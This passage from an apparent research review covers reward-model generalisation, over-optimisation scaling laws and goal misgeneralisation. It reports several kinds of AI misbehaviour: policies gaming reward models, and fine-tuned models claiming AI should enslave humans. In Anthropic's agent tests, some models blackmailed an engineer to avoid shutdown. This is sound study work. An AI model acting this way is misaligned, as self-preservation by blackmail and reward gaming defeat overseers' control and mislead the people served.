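The detector's AUROC was 0.73 for translated summaries and 0.63 for translated posts. Adding an offset $c(x)$ to both of the reward model's scores lowers the detector's output by exactly $c(x)$. The training data don't determine this offset, so the detector's performance depends on which offset the network learned.

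### Training on one dataset and testing on another

A developer can also rank answers with the reward that a DPO policy implies. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) compared this implicit reward with an explicit reward model, using three language models of 2 to 7 billion parameters and five combinations of training and test data.

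In three of the combinations, models were trained on one preference dataset and tested on five others. On data like the training set, both kinds of reward averaged about 77% accuracy over the nine pairings of model and training set. On the other datasets, explicit reward models averaged about 66% and implicit rewards about 63%. The explicit model did better in over 90% of the experiments, by up to 7 points. It also did better in the other two combinations, which changed only the prompts or only the responses.

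Lin and colleagues mention a conjecture that producing good answers is harder to learn than telling good answers from bad ones. This would put the implicit reward at a disadvantage because it depends on the policy's own probabilities. The result has exceptions. For a 2-billion-parameter model trained on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots, the implicit reward did about one point better on two of the other datasets.

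The choice of training data also mattered more than the choice between the two methods. The next table shows the accuracy of explicit reward models with 2 billion parameters on three of the datasets. HH-RLHF contains human comparisons of answers for helpfulness and harmlessness, while GPT-4 made the judgments in UltraFeedback.

| Trained on | Tested on HH-RLHF | Tested on Arena | Tested on UltraFeedback |
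|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (115,000 examples) | 70.4% | 67.4% | 63.9% |
| Arena (22,000 examples) | 54.2% | 74.1% | 66.2% |
| UltraFeedback (340,000 examples) | 58.0% | 74.4% | 77.7% |

The model trained on UltraFeedback judged Arena conversations as accurately as the model trained on Arena itself, even though the two datasets have different prompts, chatbots and judges. UltraFeedback is about 15 times as large as Arena and takes its prompts from many sources, so this is one of the clearer cases where broader data seem to have helped.

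The model trained on Arena did little better than guessing on HH-RLHF. The main reason may be conflicting judgments rather than unfamiliar inputs. The labelers for HH-RLHF sometimes had to prefer a refusal to a harmful answer, while Arena's users may have wanted the answer. If the judgments conflict, no single rule can fit both datasets, and $\lambda$ in the domain-adaptation bound measures this difficulty.

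Lin and colleagues repeated their main experiments with three random seeds, and average accuracy on the other datasets usually varied by less than 1.5 points. As with ObjectNet, models with similar averages could still disagree on individual pairs. Results can also be consistently poor. On the hard chat questions in RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, the explicit model trained on Arena was right only 36% of the time. Guessing would score 50%, so something in its training had led it to prefer the worse answer.

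The explicit reward also produced better results than the implicit one when used for training. Starting from the same DPO policy, Lin and colleagues ran two more rounds of training with each reward, in which the policy generated new answers and the reward ranked them. On a benchmark that compares answers with GPT-4's, the final policy won 13.9% of the time with the explicit reward and 11.1% with the implicit one, up from 10.1% before the extra rounds. All of these experiments used English data, and none tested rewards trained for programming or mathematical reasoning.

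### Using the reward model to find its own failures

Random changes to a text may miss the inputs on which a reward model is most wrong. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, use the reward model itself to search for those inputs. To find good answers that score too low, they start with a policy already trained to give preferred answers. At each step they take the policy's most likely next tokens and pick one that leads to a low score, with an extra term intended to keep the text fluent. The answer should still be good, because each token was one of the policy's likely choices. To find bad answers that score too high, they train a second policy on reversed preferences and pick tokens that lead to high scores.

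A new answer counts as a failure if it reverses the original ranking, for instance if a variant of the preferred answer scores below the rejected one. Pathmanathan and Huang used Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 to check that variants of good answers were still good and variants of bad ones still bad. Simpler methods, which changed words at random or prompted a language model to alter particular attributes, also found overrated bad answers but mostly failed to find underrated good ones. This suggests that underrating good answers depends on details of the particular reward model.

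In their method, REFORM, Pathmanathan and Huang add the failures to the training data with the correct ranking and train the reward model again. They applied the search to only the 5% of training pairs that the reward model already fitted best, since earlier work suggested that such pairs influence training most. The added pairs enlarged the HH-RLHF training set from 42,537 pairs to 46,790.

To test REFORM, the researchers changed answers in four ways that should not affect which one is better: adding unnecessary text, capitalising harmful words, repeating harmful phrases and misspelling harmful words. These tests are closer than translation to the second sense of instability, in which small changes to the input reverse a judgment. Ordinary reward models lost accuracy under these changes. REFORM models lost less on average, though they did slightly worse with capitalised words.

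Pathmanathan and Huang also compared REFORM with RRM, a causal method that tries to separate what makes an answer better from features that merely accompany better answers. RRM does this by rearranging the dataset's existing answers to make it eight times larger. REFORM was more robust on average with about a seventh as much data. This is plausible because rearranging existing answers can't produce a misspelling that none of them contains. A method that trains against the worst distribution near the training data, like the one Sahu and Wells analyse, is similarly limited because it covers only distributions within a distance the developer chooses.

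The extra robustness came with a small drop in accuracy on ordinary comparisons, from 63.3% to 62.7% on HH-RLHF and from 68.8% to 67.0% on a second safety dataset. Each test set had 512 pairs, so the drops amount to about three and nine pairs and may be partly noise.

The search is designed to find failures, so it can't show how common they are. Pathmanathan and Huang don't claim to find them all or to make a reward model robust to every rewording. Users' questions might almost never produce the strangest answers the search finds. Reinforcement learning is more likely to produce them, because it favours answers that the reward model overrates and may try millions of answers during training.

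## Experiments in optimising against reward models

To measure the damage when a policy exploits its reward model's errors, researchers need to know the true quality of answers that appear only during optimisation. Paying people to judge enough of these answers is expensive, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a model as the judge instead. The models they tested are small and old by now, but later researchers still use their design.

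### A model in place of the labelers

Gao and colleagues worked at OpenAI with the prompts and models from InstructGPT. The experiment had five steps:

1. They took InstructGPT's reward model, which has 6 billion parameters, and treated its scores as the truth. They called it the "gold" reward model.
2. A policy with supervised training only generated pairs of answers, and the gold model marked the higher-scoring answer in each pair as the winner. This produced 100,000 comparisons, of which they kept 10% for testing.
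3. They trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on the other 90,000. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.
4. They optimised against each proxy, either with best-of-$n$ sampling or with reinforcement learning, usually without a KL penalty.
5. As optimisation went on, they scored the answers with both the proxy and the gold model.

The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. This pattern is over-optimisation. The result is informative even if the gold model is wrong about what people want, because the experiment only needs a fixed target that the proxies learn from a finite sample.

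### The fitted curves

Gao and colleagues measured how far the policy had moved by $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{init}})}$, where $\pi$ is the optimised policy and $\pi_{\text{init}}$ the one it started from. They found that the gold score $R$ followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$$

$R$ is 0 for the starting policy and is measured in standard deviations of the gold scores. $\alpha$ describes how much optimisation raises the gold score before errors outweigh the gains, and $\beta$ describes how strongly the curve bends downwards. Each method has its own fitted values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which may depend on the proxy's size and training data. Setting the derivative to zero gives the peak of each curve.

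| | Best-of-$n$ | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance $d$ at the peak | $\alpha/2\beta$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ |
| Gold score at the peak | $\alpha^2/4\beta$ | $\beta e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ |
| Distance at which all the gain is lost | $\alpha/\beta$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta}$ |

If $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$ for best-of-$n$, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when $d=2.5$, a KL divergence of 6.25 nats. The KL divergence of best-of-$n$ is $\ln n-(n-1)/n$, so the peak comes at about 1,400 answers per prompt. Losing the whole gain would take a divergence of 25 nats, or about 200 billion answers per prompt, which is too many to sample in practice. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because each update starts from the policy the last one produced.

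Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-$n$ curve from data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted the results up to $n=60{,}000$. They chose the form of the reinforcement-learning curve because it fitted better than the alternatives they tried, but its slope is infinite at $d=0$, so it can't be right for very small $d$.

Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n sampling, both to improve the answers and to over-optimise. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score. In their set-up, a KL penalty worked like stopping the training early. It didn't improve the gold score available at a given divergence, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings.

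### Data and model size

Larger proxies were safer to optimise against. For reinforcement learning, a single value of $\alpha$ fitted proxies of every size, while $\beta$ fell smoothly, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of proxy size. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of all sizes performed barely better than chance. Beyond that, more data gave higher gold scores and less over-optimisation, but Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect. A single pass through four times as many comparisons raised the gold score substantially, but four passes through the same comparisons left it unchanged.

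Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy gained less from optimisation because it started from a higher score, but both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend. Gao and colleagues caution that none of their policies was capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that their curves might not hold for a policy that was.

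### Later tests of the curves

The same rise and fall appears in training without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning formula to methods such as DPO, using GPT-4's judgments as the gold standard. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic in KL divergence. However, a quadratic in $d$, which is the best-of-$n$ formula, fitted about equally well, so the result is stronger evidence for the rise and fall than for the logarithmic term.

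Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply the formula for data that Gao and colleagues lacked. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters and their proxies 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, chose the best answer from up to 8,192 on 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest gold score that each proxy reached. With $M$ comparisons, the peak gain followed

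$$a+b\sqrt{\ln M}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. For the smallest proxy this explained 99.2% of the variation, against 80.3% for a curve in $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for a straight line in $M$. Plain $\ln M$ explained 99.0%, so the square root is uncertain, but the growth is clearly very slow. If the formula holds beyond the data, repeating the improvement from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would take about 1.2 billion comparisons. The trend survived when they made the labels noisy enough to reverse a third of them.

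Aouad and colleagues kept 300 comparisons per prompt and added data by adding prompts, from two in the smallest dataset to 1,000 in the largest. The curve therefore combines the effect of more comparisons with the effect of a wider range of prompts, which makes it harder to interpret.

They also derive the formula from a simple model. Each possible answer has a gold score drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a share $p$ of all answers is relevant to any one prompt. If $K$ is the permitted KL divergence, no policy can gain more than

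$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

The limit from $K$ comes from the fact that the best of $N$ normal draws is about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$ above the average, while best-of-$N$ has a divergence of about $\ln N$. The limit from $M$ comes from the fact that $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ answers and provide no evidence about the rest. On this account, ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 nats more divergence.

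In this model gold scores level off but need not fall. Aouad and colleagues use an ideal proxy, which assigns the average score to any answer that nobody has compared with another. For such a proxy, the expected gold score always equals the expected proxy score. A finite dataset limits what optimisation can achieve, but gold scores fall only if the proxy departs from that ideal, for example by giving high scores without evidence. The model also leaves out generalisation, since one answer's score carries no information about another's. Real proxies do generalise, as the test prompts and their answers were all new, so the close fit is stronger evidence for the shape of the curve than for the model's explanation of it.

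### Two causes of falling quality

Quality can fall because the reward model misjudges unfamiliar answers, or because the judgments it was trained on rewarded the wrong thing, even on familiar answers. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. If its labelers preferred needless apologies, the model correctly learned a bad target. If apologies only happened to appear in answers that won for other reasons, the model went wrong when it extended the pattern to answers where an apology was out of place. More preference data on those new answers would correct the second problem but not the first.

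The gold-reward design rules out bad judgments in the labels, because the same gold model produces both the labels and the final scores. Gao and colleagues name this as the design's main limitation, since real labelers can choose answers that only appear to match what they want. Lambert notes that too much RLHF can make a model verbose, flattering or rigid even without measurable exploitation of the reward. If the gold model scored verbose answers higher, the experiment would count added verbosity as an improvement.

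So the falling gold scores must come from errors in the proxy, but these may not be errors on unfamiliar answers, since a proxy also makes mistakes on answers like those in its training data. Gao and colleagues argue that such mistakes can't explain the fall if they behave like independent, normally distributed noise, because the gold score would then still rise with the proxy score, only more slowly. They attribute the fall mainly to answers leaving the training distribution. That seems likely, but their argument doesn't establish it, because the errors may be heavy-tailed or depend on an answer's quality, as in the cases Kwa and colleagues describe.

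A more direct test changes the reward model's coverage while keeping the judgments the same. Ackermann and colleagues retrained the reward model during optimisation on its original comparisons, giving more weight to those whose answers the current policy was more likely to produce. This couldn't have corrected a bad target, yet it significantly improved results on summarisation and chatbot tasks, so some of the lost quality must have come from the shift in answers. Reweighting can't remove all of that loss, because it doesn't help with kinds of answer that are absent from the data.

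Researchers can also check whether the original judgments favoured the learned habit. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, the judgments favoured longer summaries but not lists, which suggests that the lists resulted from extrapolation by the reward model.

### Unfamiliar prompts in a large training run

In these experiments the answers became unfamiliar, but the prompts came from familiar sources. Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA encountered both unfamiliar answers and unfamiliar prompts when they trained reasoning models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, they report that prompts outside the reward model's data often made training unstable or caused it to collapse, which they attribute to misleading rewards. They therefore took their RLHF prompts from the reward model's own preference data. They don't say how many runs failed, so "often" is a judgment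 from experience and not a measured rate.

Larger reward models held up better under optimisation. Wang and colleagues trained reward models with 7 to 72 billion parameters and optimised the same policy against each. With the smallest, the policy raised its reward largely by writing longer answers, while answer lengths stayed much steadier with the largest. The policy trained against the largest also scored about 3% higher on AIME25, a 2025 mathematics competition. The smallest reward model had scored 92.0% on RewardBench and the largest 95.2%, and Wang and colleagues found that small differences between scores this high didn't reliably predict which reward model would train the better policy.

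Several changes to the algorithm partly made up for the small reward model's weakness. The next table gives the training step at which each run with the 7-billion-parameter reward model produced its best policy before collapsing. ArenaHard is a benchmark of difficult user requests, and its scores here are corrected for style.

| Method (all with a KL penalty) | Best step before collapse | ArenaHard score |
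|---|---|---|
| Loss averaged over all word-pieces | 350 | 43.1 |
| Loss averaged within each answer first | 550 | 46.6 |
| As above, with rewards squeezed to between −1 and 1 | 950 | 45.8 |

Limiting the rewards let training run longer but didn't improve the final answers by this measure. With the largest reward model and a different policy, training was stable without any of these interventions.

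Wang and colleagues also removed prompts about mathematics and competitive programming. In an early experiment, leaving the mathematics prompts in had lowered the AIME25 score by 2%. This drop is limited evidence about unfamiliar inputs, because the reward model may have been a poor judge of all mathematics, familiar or not. Its training data included science and programming questions, and Wang and colleagues say they excluded the prompts because a reward model judges such answers less reliably than an automatic checker does.

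Fairly familiar prompts produced a much larger loss. On IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys exact instructions such as a word limit, RLHF cut the score of one 8-billion-parameter model from 70.8 to 50.1. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to the overlap between IFEval's prompts and those used in RLHF, together with a reward model that favours qualities people like over strict obedience. The reward model therefore seems to have favoured the wrong thing, at least for anyone who wants the word limit obeyed.

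One kind of out-of-distribution input did no harm. When a policy ran out of space before finishing its reasoning, the program sent the unfinished text to the reward model, which had never seen such text in training. The reward model usually gave this text a low score, which usefully discouraged rambling.

### Repeated rounds of feedback

If unfamiliar answers cause much of the damage, collecting judgments on the policy's latest answers should reduce it. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict by how much. If a policy covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the final gold score should rise by

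$$\beta\,d\,\ln k$$

compared with a single round. Two rounds would add $0.69\,\beta d$, a third another 0.41 and a fourth another 0.29, so each round should help less than the one before. The prediction assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round and that the distances add up.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF. In each round, the current policy answered 1,000 instructions, a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters judged pairs of answers, and the researchers trained a new proxy reward model and optimised the policy against it for 6,000 steps. The policy had 410 million parameters, and most of the proxies had only 70 million. They compared policies restarted from the original model each round with policies that continued from the previous round. They report the overoptimisation that remained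 after each round as curves, not as a single number.

| Round | Policy restarted each time | Policy continued from the last round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gold score falls below zero beyond about 200 nats | The same |
| 2 | Smaller gap between proxy and gold | Over-optimises again and doesn't recover |
| 3 | Gap still shrinking, after which gains start to level off | Average gold score no higher than zero |
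| 4 | Gold score stays positive even at high divergence, with a little over-optimisation left | Average gold score no higher than zero |

The best results came from restarting the policy and training each proxy on the comparisons from every round so far. By the fourth round, the proxy had four times as much data as in the first, which would have helped regardless of where the data came from. But proxies trained only on the latest 1,000 comparisons also prevented the collapse. They had no more data than the first proxy, so the improvement must have come from which answers the gold model had judged. This is some of the clearest evidence that unfamiliar answers cause much of the fall.

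The first round was easy to improve on. A thousand comparisons is few, since Gao and colleagues' proxies barely beat chance with fewer than two thousand, and 200 nats is a very large divergence for a policy. The little over-optimisation that remained after four rounds can't be due to bad judgments, because the gold model defined the target. Wolf and colleagues found that the distributions of proxy and gold scores still drew apart at high divergence in every round, and fastest in the first. This happened even where the average scores were close.

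The shrinking gains agree with Gao and colleagues' prediction, but the prediction does not cover the failure of the continued policies. Gao and colleagues imagined a policy that moves a short way in each round and continues from there. Wolf and colleagues' policies moved so far in one round that they over-optimised, and further training rarely repaired them. Starting each round from a blend of the old and new policies worked better, especially with a larger proxy, but it did not repair the worst runs either.

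More frequent updates may also save labels. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system that updates the reward model and the policy as each batch of choices arrives, and selects comparisons about which the reward model is uncertain. With fewer than 20,000 labels, the system matched ordinary RLHF with 200,000. This doesn't contradict the slow growth that Aouad and colleagues found, because their theory assumes that someone chooses the comparisons before seeing any results. Asghari and colleagues also predict that a million labels would match ordinary RLHF with a billion, but this extrapolates far beyond their experiments. Their comparison measures overall performance, so it doesn't show how much of the saving comes from less over-optimisation.

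Companies have run many more than four rounds. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports on 15 successive versions of a chatbot between January 2024 and April 2025, eight of them after launch, with sustained gains in user engagement, so repeated training evidently doesn't have to end in collapse. But a live service has no gold model, and users may keep talking to a chatbot for reasons other than the quality of its answers, so developers can't separate the two causes of falling quality as they could in an experiment.

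### Automatic checkers

An automatic checker doesn't use a learned score, so the reward errors that Gao and colleagues measured can't occur. For example, a program that counts words is as accurate after a million training steps as at the start. But the rule it checks may still differ from what the developer wants.

Wang and colleagues encountered this difference when they used a checker to get models to follow exact instructions again. The checker gives a badly written summary full marks if it stays under 300 words, and in their early experiments, training on the checker alone made the models' answers worse as judged by human preference. They then adjusted the method, and the scores before and after show how much the two kinds of reward differ.

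| Model and benchmark | After supervised training | After RLHF | After all later stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, IFEval | 70.8 | 50.1 | 90.2 |
| 8 billion parameters, ArenaHard | 70.0 | 90.1 | 87.9 |
| 14 billion parameters, IFEval | 69.8 | 56.2 | 81.9 |
| 14 billion parameters, ArenaHard | 76.9 | 93.1 | 89.5 |

The later stages also included mathematics and programming, so the instruction checker isn't responsible for every change. Still, training against the reward model raised the ArenaHard score and lowered the IFEval score. The later stages, which all used other kinds of reward, recovered the IFEval score and slightly lowered the ArenaHard score.

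Because many checkers judge only the final result, developers sometimes use a process reward model, a learned model that scores each step of the reasoning. But Liu and colleagues report that such models can be severely exploited during reinforcement learning, and that rewarding only the outcome sometimes works better. They add that learned reward models in general still generalise poorly to questions of a different subject or difficulty, and to reasoning that is laid out differently.

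A fixed rule can give a worse training signal than a language model. Running tests on software repairs is slow, so Wang and colleagues scored each proposed repair by comparing it with one written by a person. In one version, a program measured how similar the two texts were. In the other, a language model judged whether the two repairs did the same thing. The starting model fixed 38.8% of the problems, which rose to 41.2% after training on textual similarity and 42.3% after training on the language model's judgments. The difference is small, but it has a plausible explanation. Two correct repairs can share hardly any text, so a low similarity score was a poor guide to whether a repair was good.

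## Experiments on how trained behaviour carries over to new situations

A policy can go wrong in a new situation even if every reward it received in training was correct. The reward depends only on what the policy does in the training situations, and several rules of behaviour may earn the same reward there. Video games are useful for studying this because code computes the reward, so no labeler can misjudge an answer.

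### The coin at the end of the level

In the platform game CoinRun, Plaut's agents ran past a coin that had been moved. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes the game's original rules. The only reward comes from collecting the coin at the far right of the level, and hitting an obstacle kills the character. A program generates the levels, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a route.

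In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on a version of the game CoinRun in which the coin was always at the end of the level. They then moved the coin to random places that the character could reach. The agents still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, where the agent keeps its skills in the new situation but uses them for something other than what is rewarded. In a failure of capability, the agent would instead die or get stuck.

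The reward could not have separated the two goals. In training, every run that reached the coin also reached the end of the level, so for every run $\tau$

$$R_{\text{coin}}(\tau)=R_{\text{end}}(\tau)$$

In its simplest form, reinforcement learning changes the policy $\pi$ in the direction $\mathbb{E}\left[R(\tau)\,\nabla\log\pi(\tau)\right]$, which depends on the reward function only through its values $R(\tau)$. If the researchers had rewarded the agent for reaching the end instead of the coin, and kept the same random seed, the algorithm would have received the same rewards at every step and produced an agent with identical weights. The preference for running right must therefore come from the algorithm's inductive bias. Langosco and colleagues suggest that "move right" was easier to learn than "move to the coin".

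Even when the coin is moved, it often lies in the agent's path, so success rates need to be compared with a baseline. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper on correcting the fault, reports that a standard agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that this small difference may only reflect the standard agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

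"Run to the end" is also too simple a description of what the agent learned. The training method uses two networks, an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates future reward. The critic gave its highest values to positions beside the end wall, whether or not a coin was visible. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the actor went straight through it all 114 times it got there, leaving the positions the critic rated highest. Although the two networks had trained together on the same levels, they had learned different substitutes for the coin.

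### What a few different levels change

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of training levels, agents were much more likely to go for the coin in the test levels, even though ignoring it in training would have lost them little reward. If an agent that runs right and ignores the coin still hits it on about 55% of the randomized levels, it misses the coin on about 45% of that 2%, and so loses less than 1% of its total reward.

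*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level could find coins anywhere in it. Most of those positions were absent from training, so the agents succeeded on unfamiliar inputs by most definitions researchers use.

In other games, agents needed more varied training to learn the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze, and it still went there when they moved the cheese. They then trained agents with the cheese placed at different spots in a region around the corner. These agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large, even though going to the corner no longer always led to the cheese.

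In another maze, the agent was trained to reach a yellow line, then tested with a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it had learned the colour more than the shape. The reward did not distinguish between the two, so whether this was correct generalisation or a failure depends on whether the developer wanted yellow objects or lines.

CoinRun is a counterexample to the conjecture that an agent too far from its training data to behave as intended will also be too confused to do much damage. Some people have hoped this is true, and the forum post *Is there a ML agent that abandons it's utility function out-of-distribution* bases the conjecture on a remark by the AI researcher Paul Christiano that a model's behaviour can only be intelligent where training has exercised it. A reply to the post offers CoinRun as the counterexample. The result is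 still consistent with Christiano's remark, because the agent had practised running and jumping on every training level, and only the connection between those skills and the coin failed. Another reply notes that the abstractions behind an agent's goals may fail sooner than those behind its abilities.

### Selecting among behaviours a model already has

A language model arrives at reinforcement learning with many possible behaviours already in place, and the reward may only change how often each one appears. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built a deliberately simple case. They treat the model as a mixture of fixed behaviours $\pi_i$ with weights $w_i$, where $w_i$ is proportional to $e^{\eta_i}$ and training adjusts the numbers $\eta_i$. Following the gradient of the average reward gives

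$$\frac{d\eta_i}{dt}=w_i\,(r_i-\bar r)$$

Here $r_i$ is the average reward of behaviour $i$ on the training prompts, and $\bar r$ is the average for the whole mixture. The equation does not include what a behaviour does on any other prompt.

Barzdukas and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model, Gemma 3 1B, to answer as one of two characters. "Alice" answers multiple-choice questions correctly when the prompt begins with the label A and refuses when it begins with the label B. "Bob" does the reverse. After fine-tuning, the model used each name about half the time. They then ran reinforcement learning on A-labelled questions only, rewarding correct answers. Accuracy on those questions rose from 40% to 63%, while accuracy on the same questions with label B fell from 40% to zero. Training on B-labelled questions instead had the opposite effect. The researchers used five random seeds and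 saw the same pattern with three other models, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

The model had not lost any knowledge, since the questions were identical. It failed because training selected Alice, who refuses B. Barzdukas and colleagues built these refusals into the experiment, and they caution that their construction may not resemble natural failures. The experiment shows that performance can improve on training tasks while collapsing elsewhere, but it doesn't measure how often this happens.

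Their mathematics also shows how chance could become important. If two behaviours earn the same top reward $r^*$, the equation above gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{w_i}{w_j}=(r^*-\bar r)(w_i-w_j)$$

so the more common of the two keeps gaining on the other as long as any worse behaviour remains in the mixture. A small accidental difference at the start of training could therefore become a large one by the end. That would be instability across training runs, and it requires behaviours that the reward can't tell apart and that start out almost equally common.

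### Narrow training with broad effects

The harm in Barzdukas and colleagues' experiment stayed within question-answering, but Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe a much wider effect in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write computer code with security flaws, and the model then behaved badly on subjects unrelated to code, sometimes claiming, for example, that AI should enslave humans. According to Nature Asia's Japanese summary of the paper (2026), the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time and gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a selected set of unrelated questions, compared with none for the original GPT-4o. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. Because the model was trained to copy example answers (supervised training), the result is evidence about fine-tuning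 in general and only indirectly about feedback.

The flawed code alone doesn't explain the effect. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that it did not appear when the researchers trained models on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational. In the educational version, the model learns to write the same kind of code, but the user has asked for the flaws and nobody is being deceived.

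Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the 20% figure comes from eight questions that the original researchers picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%. They repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models with 240 unfinished sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". One model finished this sentence with "end the friendship" after training on secure code, but described tracking the person down with a gun after training on insecure code.

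Schreiber and Goldstein had a language model grade the completions from 0 to 10, then measured how much worse the insecure version scored than the secure one. GPT-4o showed the effect again. Only five of the open models showed it in at least one of two training runs.

| Model | Parameters | Drop in score, first run | Drop in score, second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 |
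| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

For each of the last three models, the result was significant in only one of the two runs, but the other run also showed a drop. A result that misses significance isn't evidence of no effect. The runs seem to have differed in the size of the drop, though two runs per model are too few to measure that variation well.

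In its first run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the insecure-coding skill by step 8 of 40, and its answers on other subjects became sharply worse only after that. Across the seven runs that showed the effect, models had learned an average of 93% of the skill at the last saved version without significant misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that developers can avoid most of the problem by stopping early. However, their test could have missed small effects in those versions, and developers need to know what to measure before they can decide when to stop.

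### Predicting the broad effects

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) offers evidence that properties of a model before fine-tuning predict the broad effects of fine-tuning. A language model processes text as long lists of numbers called activations, and the paper identifies a few directions in them that four unrelated kinds of harmful fine-tuning have in common. These directions were already present before fine-tuning. When the researchers removed them from the activations throughout fine-tuning, the rate of broad misalignment fell from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to the original model without any fine-tuning produced misalignment at rates of up to 45.4%.

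*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) found that misalignment was broad but uneven across test questions, and that a model's activations on a question before fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answer would be afterwards. The researchers also varied the learning schedule to look for a better solution, but found no strong run that fitted the narrow data equally well and produced better behaviour elsewhere.

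One explanation is that the model treats the training data as evidence about who would write it. A programmer who quietly plants security flaws is probably untrustworthy in other ways, but the same isn't true of a teacher who writes flawed examples for a class. This would explain the result of the educational control. Schreiber and Goldstein instead emphasise the erosion of earlier alignment, because models that started out better aligned deteriorated more. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the cause as still contested, with some researchers attributing the effect to a latent persona, others to the intent that the data imply, and others to the training process itself.

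### Safety training on chats, tested on agents

Commercial developers face the same problem when a model's uses change faster than its safety training. In 2025 Anthropic published tests in which language models from several companies acted as agents, using tools such as email with little supervision. In one fictional case, the model received information that the engineer about to shut it down was having an affair, and some models tried to blackmail him. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigated the cause of this behaviour in Anthropic's Claude 4 models.

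Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations. The safety training might have rewarded bad behaviour by accident, other training might have generalised badly, or the safety training might have had a gap. They now think the gap was largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools. This had been enough for models used mostly for chat, but it did not carry over reliably to agents. Safety training has also failed on requests in unusual forms, and the faults they found in Claude 4 included greater susceptibility to such "jailbreaks".

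Part of their evidence is that alignment improved during further reinforcement learning, which shouldn't happen if the rewards were encouraging blackmail. But those runs used only environments aimed at harmlessness, so they are better evidence against the first explanation than the second. A more direct test kept the users' messages the same but added tool definitions and more varied background instructions. The tools were never useful for the request, and every conversation still included a human user. Behaviour in the agent tests still improved faster, by a small but significant amount.

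Kutasov and colleagues suggest that in situations safety training doesn't cover well, a model falls back on what it learned from its pretraining text, including science fiction about dangerous AI. When they replaced the name Claude with a random name in one scenario, the AI misbehaved significantly more often. This complicates Millidge's argument that models learn human values from pretraining, because the same text includes stories about machines that lack those values.

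### Instructions and rules that carried over

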